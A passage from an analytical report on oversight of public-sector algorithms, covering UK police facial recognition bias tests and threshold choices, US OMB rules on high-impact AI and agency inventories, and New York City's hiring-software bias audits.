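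| Threshold | Right person returned | Wrong candidate, all | White | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

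The figures at 0.80 attracted most of the attention. The Home Office and the police have refused to say which threshold forces actually use, but the Home Office said that at the operational setting the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches, which fits a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. If forces use 0.75 or 0.70, wrong candidates are far more common than at 0.80. In its summary, the Home Office wrote that the software was more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances", which understates the results in any of the bottom three rows.

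Chance is unlikely to explain these gaps. At 0.80, the rates for Black women and Black men differ by 9.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.6 (z ≈ 3.6). Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand tests. The laboratory also seems to have accounted for the fact that ten pictures of one volunteer are not independent, since its standard error for the overall rate is 0.5 points, about twice what 3,914 unrelated searches would give.

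The size of the disparity is harder to express in one number. Press reports said that the software returned wrong candidates almost 100 times as often for Black women as for white women at certain settings. That ratio is unstable because the rate for white women at a threshold of 0.80 was 0.1%, or roughly one search. Black women's rate was 12 times that of white women at 0.75 and about five times at 0.70. Across these three thresholds, the gap grew from 10 to 35 to 57 percentage points, so a reader who saw only the ratios would wrongly think that lowering the threshold made the software fairer.

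Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every wrong candidate but created another disparity. The software then returned the right person in 98% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers. Those misses harm the police and victims of crime much more than the people the software fails to find.

### What the false positive rate measures

The right-hand columns show what the laboratory calls the false positive identification rate. It counts searches, sorted by the group of the person in the probe image. A wrong match puts people whose custody photographs are in the database at risk, rather than the person in the probe image, because it directs the police to somebody else. Most candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe image, so errors in searches for Black women mostly affect other Black women.

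The 9.9% rate is the share of searches for Black women not in the database that still return a candidate. It does not mean that a Black woman in the database has a one in ten chance of appearing on a list. It also differs from the false discovery rate, which depends on how often the person police are looking for is in the database. If police run 1,000 searches for Black women at a threshold of 0.80 and half of the women are in the database, about 497 searches return the right person and 50 return only wrong ones, so 9% of the searches with candidates are false leads. If only one woman in ten is in the database, the figures are 99 and 89, and nearly half are false leads.

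Real searches also differ from the test in ways that affect the rates. CCTV images are often much worse than the volunteers' photographs. The police database is about a hundred times the size of the test collection, so each search covers many more strangers who might look similar, and false positive rates in service are probably higher at the same threshold. But the test collection held as many Black and Asian faces as white ones. If the police database has a smaller share of them, searches for Black and Asian people will find fewer lookalikes, and the test will have overstated the disparity somewhat.

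The laboratory estimated how the errors would be distributed if the people in the probe images resembled the people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the wrong faces at the top of the list, though they account for about 1% of the arrests in the data it used. Asian men would make up 27%, compared with 7% of arrests, and white men 29%, compared with 69%. The laboratory pointed out that the choice of whom to search for can affect these shares more than the algorithm does.

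### A month at the stricter setting

The police chiefs knew something was wrong before the laboratory's report was finished. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office had found as early as 2022 that the software produced more false positives for women than for men and that its performance varied between racial groups. In the same tests, it produced seven times as many correct matches as the previous version, which helps to explain why forces liked it. After hearing the laboratory's findings in September 2024, the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a threshold high enough to reduce the bias significantly.

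The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. According to council documents that the two journalists saw, the change greatly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and gender but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of little benefit. The following month they got the old threshold back.

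Raising the threshold was a reasonable first response. It was very easy to introduce, the chiefs could reverse it at any time, and it directly addressed the fault the laboratory had measured. The justification for returning to the old threshold was much weaker.

### How many of the lost leads were real

At 25,000 searches a month, the stricter setting cut the number that returned a candidate from 14,000 (56%) to 3,500 (14%), a drop of about 10,500. How much the police lost depends on how many of those 10,500 searches had found the right person. If 60% had, the police lost 6,300 good leads a month, some of them perhaps in rape or murder cases. If 3% had, they lost 315 good leads and avoided more than 10,000 lists that contained only the wrong people.

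No published figure shows which of these is closer to the truth. The documents behind the reversal give the number of searches that returned a possible match, and forces treated the fall in that number as a fall in useful leads. But the number doesn't measure whether the matches were correct, since a system that returned a random stranger for every search would score 100%.

The laboratory's results give a rough upper limit on the number of good leads lost. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 reduced the share of right people returned from 99.8% to 91.9%. If police images behaved like the test images, and both police settings lay in that range, the stricter setting would have kept at least 92% of the good leads. These would all be among the 14% of searches that still returned a candidate, so at most about 15.2% of all searches could have produced good leads before the change. The loss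 would be at most 1.2% of 25,000 searches, or about 300 a month. The other leads lost, at least 10,200 a month, would have been false.

That calculation probably makes the stricter setting look better than it is. Correct matches from blurred or badly lit pictures score lower than those from clear photographs, so a higher threshold can discard many correct matches in real police work. The forces may have been right that they were losing good leads, but they would have needed to count them to show it.

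The closest figures to a count come from Scotland. Police Professional's *Poor quality custody photos could lead to crimes not being detected* reported that Police Scotland found a potential match in only 2% of its retrospective searches, most of which use the same national database. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner recorded 3,813 such searches by the force in 2023–24, so 2% is fewer than 80 matches. If the Scottish figure counts only matches that operators kept after review, while the 56% counts every list the software produced, then operators may be rejecting nearly everything they see. The two figures may also reflect different images or thresholds, so the comparison is weak evidence.

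Police could have measured this within weeks. Operators already look at every candidate, so forces only had to record which ones they rejected and which ones other evidence later confirmed. Meanwhile, they could have kept the stricter threshold and rerun a random sample of searches at the old one to see which leads they were missing. Suppose they had followed up 400 searches that returned candidates only at the old threshold, slightly more than a day's worth, and found the right person in 10% of them. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 13%, which is precise enough to show whether the stricter threshold was losing many real leads or mostly removing wrong candidates.

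They could also have tried a threshold between the two. In the test, a threshold of 0.85 removed more than nine tenths of the wrong candidates returned at 0.80, and the software still returned the right person in 97.4% of searches. The laboratory found that the remaining differences in false positives between groups were not statistically significant. Real images would have given different numbers, but the published accounts mention only the setting that police found useless and the one that everybody involved knew was biased.

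### Human review as a reason for not acting

The Home Office and the police defend the lower threshold mainly by pointing out that a trained operator and an investigating officer review every possible match, and that the software makes no decisions. These checks existed before the test, and afterwards the police reissued their training and guidance to remind users of them. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

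This argument is serious. If an operator glances at a wrong face and rejects it, the person in the photograph suffers very little, whereas a missed match can leave a violent offender free. The laboratory's definition of an equitable system also accepts differences between groups if they make no practical difference to the people concerned. But the police excused the fault found in the test by relying on operators to catch the errors. The test did not cover whether operators do so, and the police have published no measurement of it.

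Human review also reduces the total number of errors more than it reduces the disparity between groups. Suppose operators wrongly accept 2% of false candidates in every group. In searches at 0.80 for people outside the database, that leaves about 2 wrongful matches per 1,000 searches for Black women and 0.08 per 1,000 for Black men. Review has removed 98% of the errors, but the rate for Black women is still 25 times the rate for Black men. To equalise the rates, operators would have to be more careful with the groups that the software gets wrong most often. Their task is also hard because the software has picked out the closest lookalikes from 19 million photographs.

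The lack of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence of safety, because reports depend on forces noticing their mistakes, tracing them to a face search and disclosing them. Wrong matches can also harm people who are not arrested. Wilding and Boffey noted that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a wrong match. They mention Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner wrongly identified by the Metropolitan Police's live cameras, which are a separate system. Officers did not arrest him, but he says they held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

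The elected officials who oversee local forces were unconvinced by the good record. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues described "a concerning in-built bias", said that police had put the software into use without adequate safeguards, and attributed the absence of known harm more to luck than to design. Pete Fussey, a criminologist who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and doubted that this argument would survive a legal challenge. He added that wrong matches also waste police time, which the forces did not mention when they complained about lost leads.

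### Fourteen months without publication

Police ran about 350,000 more searches between the reversal and the publication of the test, an estimate based on the Home Office's monthly rate. During that time, in 2025, the police inspectorate for England and Wales urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective facial recognition and to check images against the national database before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025).

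The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, could have intervened if it had known about the bias, but it found out only in late November 2025, about a week before the public did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said it was "disappointing that we had not previously been told", despite her office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police about this kind of work. She asked the Home Office for urgent clarity. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, said that meaningful oversight required the timely publication of research.

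The Home Office was not slow to publish the laboratory's final report, which is dated October 2025 and came out on 4 December. But the findings had been firm enough in September 2024 for police chiefs to change a national setting because of them, and they could have told the regulator then. Because they didn't, only the software's users and suppliers were in the discussion when forces asked for the old threshold back. Amsterdam's official, by contrast, stopped Smart Check partly because he expected other politicians to hold its bias against him.

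Publication led to some action. On the day the Home Office released the test, it opened a public consultation on a law for police facial recognition and announced that it had asked the police inspectorate to investigate. It did not announce a higher threshold.

### The 2026 inspection

The inspectors reported on retrospective facial recognition (RFR) in November 2026, and their findings undermine the argument from human review. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to Guardian coverage reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some did not always look for enough other evidence before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that users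 had submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. The algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

These findings show that the safeguard had gaps in practice a year after the police had reissued the guidance meant to secure it. They do not show how often review fails, since "some investigators" could mean a handful or a third of them. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the police chiefs, responded that policing remained committed to ethical and proportionate use, and was pleased that the inspectors had recognised the technology's "exciting possibilities".

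The inspection also found that police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and that 74% of them returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software. If that percentage counts the same thing as the earlier 56%, officers now receive possible matches more often than they did before the chiefs tried to restrict them. CaraComp does not report how many of the matches were correct. The inspectors found that police do not always log their use of the software, which would make that number hard to work out afterwards.

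The Information Commissioner's Office has audited five police forces that use facial recognition. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reported that the forces accepted all 107 of its recommendations at least in part, including those to check that the systems are accurate and to reduce the risk of bias.

### The replacement and the proposed law

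The Home Office's main remedy is a new algorithm from Idemia. In December 2025 the department planned to test it early in 2026 and expected forces to be using it that year, but *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a Home Office announcement of 4 November, says that forces can start introducing it "from next year", meaning 2027. Forces are still searching with Cognitec's 2020 version. Cognitec has updated its algorithm several times since then, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, so a newer version of the same product might have been a quicker fix.

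The announcement describes the replacement as "without bias". The separate Home Office *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test of the Idemia software makes a narrower claim, that the software has settings at which it is highly accurate and shows no significant variation between groups. The old software also had a setting, 0.90, at which it returned no wrong candidates for any group in the test, but the police found a stricter setting unworkable within a month. The new software may well lose fewer good matches at its fair settings, which would give police much less reason to lower the threshold. Still, the Home Office says police can consider changing the national settings "as a matter of operational policy". It promises to monitor accuracy and fairness in use, which would be an improvement if it includes counting how many candidates turn out to be right.

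The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published on the same day as the announcement, also proposes a statute for police use of these technologies and a single new independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The law would require independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. If a force broke the rules, the body could in extreme cases ask a court for an injunction to stop it using the technology.

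Such a watchdog would have made a difference in October 2024 if someone had told it about the test and the rules had made the lower threshold a breach. The announcement does not say how large a disparity would be unacceptable, or how soon a force or the Home Office would have to disclose one. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked who would decide whether a particular use was acceptable, and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise.

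When he made that statement on 17 November 2026, the government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament. Eight days later, the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, citing concerns about bias in facial recognition and an abandoned attempt to modernise the Police National Database (*New inquiry*, 2026). The committee is taking written evidence until 3 February.

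## The rule that US federal agencies test high-impact AI or stop using it

US federal agencies have a specific rule about when to stop using a system, which neither Amsterdam nor the British police had. Russell Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued it in the memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), usually known as M-25-21. The memorandum required agencies to test their riskiest AI systems and take several other precautions by 3 April 2026, or stop using those systems.

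The rule is much stricter about procedures than about results. An agency must stop using a risky system that nobody has tested, but it may be able to keep using one that performed badly when tested.

### Which systems the rule covers

The rule applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to things like housing, credit, jobs and government services. The definition also covers effects on critical infrastructure and strategic assets. A system can be high-impact even if a human makes the final decision.

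Vought listed fifteen kinds of use that agencies should presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, detecting benefit fraud, screening job applicants and biometric identification by law enforcement. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition can exempt it by notifying the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The rule does not cover intelligence agencies or national security systems.

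### Seven practices and a signature

For each high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices:

1. test the system before deployment
2. complete an impact assessment
3. monitor the system while it is in use
4. train the people who operate it
5. provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
6. offer the people it affects a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
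7. let users and the public give feedback

An agency that cannot see a vendor's code or model still has to test the system, for example by sending it queries and checking the answers.

The impact assessment has to compare the system's expected benefits with the agency's existing process. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system then reviews the assessment and records any concerns. Finally, an official signs to accept the risk. This official must receive the reviewer's comments but does not have to follow them. Vought encouraged agencies to give the job to officials responsible for what the system is meant to achieve, at the lowest appropriate level. These officials know the system well, but they also have the most to lose if it stops.

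Agencies can avoid some or all of these practices in two ways. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer has certified it. People should be able to opt out of a pilot "when possible", and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons.

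Every agency also has to publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses, but the Defense Department does not have to list its uses individually. It had 378 of them in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so a person whom a system wrongly matches or rejects cannot use the memorandum to make an agency switch the system off. Enforcement depends on the agencies themselves and on OMB, which can request their records.

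### Two triggers

If a high-impact system lacks any of the minimum practices, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. This trigger depends only on whether the agency has completed certain procedures.

The trigger for poor performance is weaker. When a system "is not performing at an appropriate level", the agency must have a plan to discontinue it until the agency has taken steps to comply with the memorandum. If the agency cannot properly reduce the risks, it must stop using the system altogether. Vought did not define "an appropriate level" or say who should decide it. The condition for resuming use is odd, because a system can comply with all seven practices and still be inaccurate.

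In laboratory tests, the British police software returned many wrong candidates at low thresholds and no wrong ones at the strictest. An American agency could use it at any threshold and truthfully report that it had completed pre-deployment testing, so that report alone would not show how accurate the software was at the threshold the agency chose.

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, focused more on results than M-25-21, which replaced it. M-24-10 applied to "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, two categories that Vought merged into the high-impact category.

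| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum practice is missing | Stop using the system until it complies | Safely discontinue the system |
| What tests should show | That the system will achieve its benefits and the risks are under control, "or else the agency should not use the AI" | No required result |
| Problems during use | Stop if risks exceed "an acceptable level" and the agency cannot reduce them enough | Have a plan to discontinue if performance is below "an appropriate level"; stop if proper mitigation is impossible |
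| Differences between groups | Test for significant disparities; stop if the agency cannot adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination | No separate test; the impact assessment and monitoring should cover possible discrimination |
| Exempting a listed use | Only the chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment, with a report to OMB within 30 days | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
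| Pilots with real cases | No general exemption | Exempt under certain conditions |

The older memorandum, M-24-10, did not define "an acceptable level" either, so an agency could have chosen a lenient one. The more important difference is what the agency has to show. Under M-24-10, an agency was supposed to show through its test results that a system was good enough to use, so a bad or inconclusive result counted against the system, whereas M-25-21 requires the agency to show that it ran a test. However, M-24-10 said that agencies "should" demonstrate that a system was good enough, which is weaker than the "must" in many of its other requirements.

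A trigger based on procedures is relatively easy to apply, because OMB can find out whether an appeal process exists without arguing about sample sizes or what error rate is acceptable for each system. Procedures can also reveal faults, because an official who has to write down how a system might harm people may notice something the developers missed. But such a trigger can stop an accurate medical tool because its paperwork is incomplete and leave a much worse system with complete paperwork in use.

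### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Reporters for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. The Department of Veterans Affairs had the most high-impact uses, 215 of the government's 445, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Many of those were not yet in full use, and the department filled in all nine risk-management fields for the 90 that were. It moved another four back to the pre-deployment stage or retired them, which exempted them from the requirements.

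The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the standards. Its new inventory listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. NASA said its only high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete and that staff were still developing the monitoring. The General Services Administration said it had not needed to stop anything, though its inventory did not classify uses by risk.

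Some agencies decided that systems they had classified as high-impact were not. The Energy Department reclassified its only two deployed high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system. These changes may well have been right, since a general office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But reclassifying a system also removes the duty to test it, and takes much less time than testing.

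Waivers were rare. The Energy Department had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it had classified the tool as not high-impact and so did not need a waiver.

The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had not published updated inventories when FedScoop reported, and they did not respond to its questions. A partial government shutdown had restricted Homeland Security's work for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, did not accept this as an excuse because "people knew this deadline was coming up". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

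Two later counts suggest that compliance was poor, though neither measures it directly. In mid-April, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked at least some of the required information about safeguards. In August, AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counted the answers in OMB's combined file for all 445 high-impact uses. Agencies reported completed testing for 45 uses and unfinished testing for 82, and gave no answer for the other 318. They reported an established appeal process for only 16.

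OMB requires answers only for fully deployed systems, so many of the 318 blanks probably belong to pilots, plans and retired systems. The combined file also seems to be out of date. Veterans Affairs alone claimed to have met the requirements for 90 systems, twice as many as the file lists with completed testing in the whole government. A reader therefore has to check each agency's website for its current claims.

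### A principal basis or just an input

OMB's combined inventory contains 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Brookings matched more than a thousand uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had called rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 were still in the stricter category a year later and 32 were not. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the system's output was not the principal basis for a decision.

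Homeland Security relied heavily on this reason. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the department listed 51 active uses as high-impact and exempted another 46 that it had presumed to be high-impact. One of the 46 was ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department argued that ELITE's outputs are "limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect anyone.

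This is a reasonable reading of the definition, and it keeps the requirements from covering every program that supplies a fact to an official. But an address can determine whose door officers knock on, even if they have other reasons for choosing whom to arrest. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who contributed to M-24-10, said it is often hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision, because many systems inform a human who then decides. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

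M-24-10 already told agencies to consider whether an output was "a principal basis" for a decision, but it presumed that AI used for a listed purpose was covered. M-25-21 includes the phrase in the presumption itself. Together with the easier procedure for exemptions, this gives agencies more room to exclude systems that assist a human.

Federal agencies may soon use more AI in hiring. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy for the government, said that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably does not need the extra safeguards for high-impact AI (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). Yet "pre-employment screening" is on Vought's list of uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact. If a program ranks 500 applicants and a manager reads only the top 20, the program has in practice rejected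 the other 480, even though the manager makes every hiring decision.

### Mobile Fortify

Homeland Security did not try to exempt Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to identify people in the field. An agent uses a phone to photograph a person's face, fingerprints or identity document. The app sends the data to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose software compares it with government records and returns possible matches with biographic information. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that the databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images, and that agents had used the app on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants.

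Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using the app on 20 May 2025. Eight months later, in its 2025 *AI Use Case Inventory*, Homeland Security listed ICE's use as deployed and high-impact. ICE answered "in-progress" for pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment, the independent review, monitoring, operator training, the fail-safe, the appeal process and user feedback. It had not yet identified the app's potential impacts and wrote that it would do so during the impact assessment.

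It is unclear whether this broke the rule at the time. M-25-21 tells agencies to complete an impact assessment before deploying any high-impact system, but it also gave them a year to document the minimum practices. The deadline under M-24-10 had passed in December 2024, so if ICE had launched the app under that memorandum, it would have needed to complete its testing and impact assessment first or obtain a waiver. OMB replaced M-24-10 seven weeks before the launch, which gave agencies a new deadline.

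Members of Congress had asked ICE whether anyone tested the app before agents used it. MeriTalk, a trade publication, found a partial answer in the inventory, where ICE wrote that it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the underlying models. ICE explained that CBP owns and operates the models, and referred readers to CBP's entry. This is a poor reason for ICE not to test them, since M-25-21 describes how to test a model that an agency cannot inspect. CBP's tests might not be enough anyway, because ICE's agents take pictures with phones in the street, and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had already called for new tests where the conditions of use differ.

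The agencies' privacy review was also limited. They had completed a privacy threshold analysis, a preliminary check that determines whether a system needs a full privacy impact assessment. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and other groups objected in a letter (EPIC, 2025) that ICE had not done a full assessment specifically for Mobile Fortify, although the preliminary analysis indicated that one was required. Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* described the analysis as "just strong enough to move fast" but too weak to withstand sustained scrutiny from Congress or the courts.

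By 3 April 2026, ICE had to complete the missing practices, obtain waivers or stop using the app. Homeland Security published nothing at the time to show which of these ICE had done. FedScoop's report on the deadline still described the app as in use. In June, *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE planned to give potentially more than a thousand agencies a facial recognition app for checking immigration status. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) described a Homeland Security document containing similar plans.

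The department finally updated its inventory in July and had generally filled in the risk-management fields for high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Mobile Fortify was not among the four uses the department had retired since January. The article does not describe the app's entry, so it is unclear whether or when ICE completed the testing and impact assessment. Even a completed entry in July would not show that ICE had met the April deadline. Anex-Ries said there were "pretty big questions" about what had happened in between.

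Other changes in the July inventory show how an agency can satisfy the rule without finishing the work. ICE moved a licence-plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to the pilot stage, where the minimum practices do not fully apply. It also deleted the tool's safeguard fields, all marked "in-progress". CBP decided that an identity app for travellers was not high-impact, gave no reason in the inventory, and erased the safeguard information it had already supplied. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary and justification for each such decision.

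The deadline may also have led to some corrections. ICE retired two high-impact systems. One was the "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. The other was a program for screening job applicants' résumés, which it had introduced only in January. Wirtschafter guessed that the Hurricane Score had not helped ICE as intended, but outsiders cannot tell whether ICE acted because of a bad result, an unfinished assessment or something unrelated to the rule.

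### What outsiders can learn from the inventories

The inventories are much more informative than the bare list of names and descriptions that Engler criticised in 2022. Readers can learn what problem a system is meant to solve, who supplied it, whether it uses personal information and which demographic variables it takes as inputs. Without the inventories, the public would not have known that ICE was using a high-impact app with eight unfinished safeguards. Journalists noticed the reclassified systems and deleted fields by comparing versions of the inventories.

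But the inventories do not have to include test results. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists every field that an agency may have to complete. One is a multiple-choice question about whether the agency has conducted pre-deployment testing, and another is for a description of the data used to train or evaluate the model. No field covers the error rate, the number of cases in the test, the results for different groups, the score threshold or a comparison with the process that the system replaces.

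The inventory's entry for Mobile Fortify leaves out nearly all the kinds of information that the National Physical Laboratory published about the British software. The American databases hold more than 60 times as many face images as the British police database, so wrong matches could be more common if agents search a large part of them. The inventory does not show how often the app returns the wrong person, or whether it does so more often for some groups, and it would not show this even if ICE had answered "yes" to every question about safeguards.

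Audits of the inventories have the same limitation if they check only whether the required information is there. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reported that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in February 2026 that Homeland Security's inventory contained the required information, although the entries contained little information about how well the enforcement tools perform. The same inventory listed Mobile Fortify's safeguards as unfinished. Such audits can still find basic failures. GAO (2026) found that the Small Business Administration did not publish an inventory until March 2026, although the requirement dates to 2020. Its officials could not work out why, and blamed missing documentation and staff turnover.

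Agencies have legitimate reasons to withhold some details. The Justice Department said in its *AI Inventory* (2025) that it had left out sensitive law enforcement information, using the same standard as for freedom of information requests, and had preferred to publish part of an entry rather than withhold all of it. OMB allows this but forbids agencies to withhold a use to avoid embarrassment or hide inefficiency. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, still found it "extremely difficult" to tell how good the department's tools were or who was testing them, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*.

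The need for secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold error rates than to withhold the details of an investigation. The Home Office published its laboratory's results for five thresholds but kept the police's operational threshold secret. An American agency could also publish results for several thresholds without revealing which one it uses.

OMB could also fix much of the performance trigger's weakness by adding a few fields to its form. Before each test, the agency would state the error rate at which it would pause the system, and afterwards it would publish the result next to that figure. Each agency could choose a number that suited its system, so OMB would not need a single standard for both medical tools and licence-plate readers. Some agencies would choose lenient numbers, but outsiders could then challenge a specific figure.

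## New York City's published bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 has a similar trigger for private employers. An employer violates it by using certain hiring software without a yearly bias audit, but not by using software whose audit found a large disparity. The city council passed the law in late 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

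### What employers have to audit and publish

The law covers "automated employment decision tools" used in hiring and promotion. The definition, which CIO Dive quotes, includes any process based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation and that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. A program that ranks résumés can qualify, but one that only schedules interviews does not.

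DCWP's rules narrowed this definition. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors. The research institute Data & Society objected to a draft of the rules in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, partly because it considered the definition too narrow. Under the final wording, an employer that bases 40% of its decision on a program's score, 30% on an interview and 30% on references must commission an audit, but one that gives the score and the interview 50% each does not have to, although it relies on the program more.

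The auditor must be independent and must compare the sexes, the federal race and ethnicity categories, and the combinations of the two. For each group, the audit reports the selection rate, meaning the share of applicants the tool advances, and the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 1 for men and 0.8 for women. When a tool gives only scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

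The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates can ask for a different process, but the employer has to provide one only if another law, such as disability law, requires it. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Most employers lease their tools from the companies that build them, but those companies have no duties under the law.

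Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio and requires no particular response to a low one, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.3 has complied. When the council passed the bill, The Star's *New York City aims to be first to rein in AI hiring* (2021) incorrectly described it as a ban on hiring tools unless a yearly audit "can show they won't discriminate". Other discrimination laws still apply, but a different city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's own discrimination law.

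### The four-fifths rule

Most people who read these audits judge the ratios by the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which date from 1978, as the law firm Constangy notes in *The Big Ten*. A panel advising California's fair employment commission had adopted the four-fifths figure earlier in the 1970s.

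Adverse impact, or disparate impact, occurs when an employer applies the same criterion to everyone but it excludes one group more than another. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 can make this unlawful even if the employer did not intend it. Courts have traditionally let the employer defend the criterion by showing that it serves a legitimate business purpose, and the applicant can then point to an alternative that discriminates less. A ratio of 0.75 is therefore a reason to investigate what a test measures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb".

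The rule is easy to apply, but it can miss large disparities when a tool selects most applicants. If a tool passes 98% of men and 90% of women, the impact ratio is 0.92, even though the tool rejects women five times as often as men. The rule also doesn't account for how many people applied.

### Where the ratio and the significance test disagree

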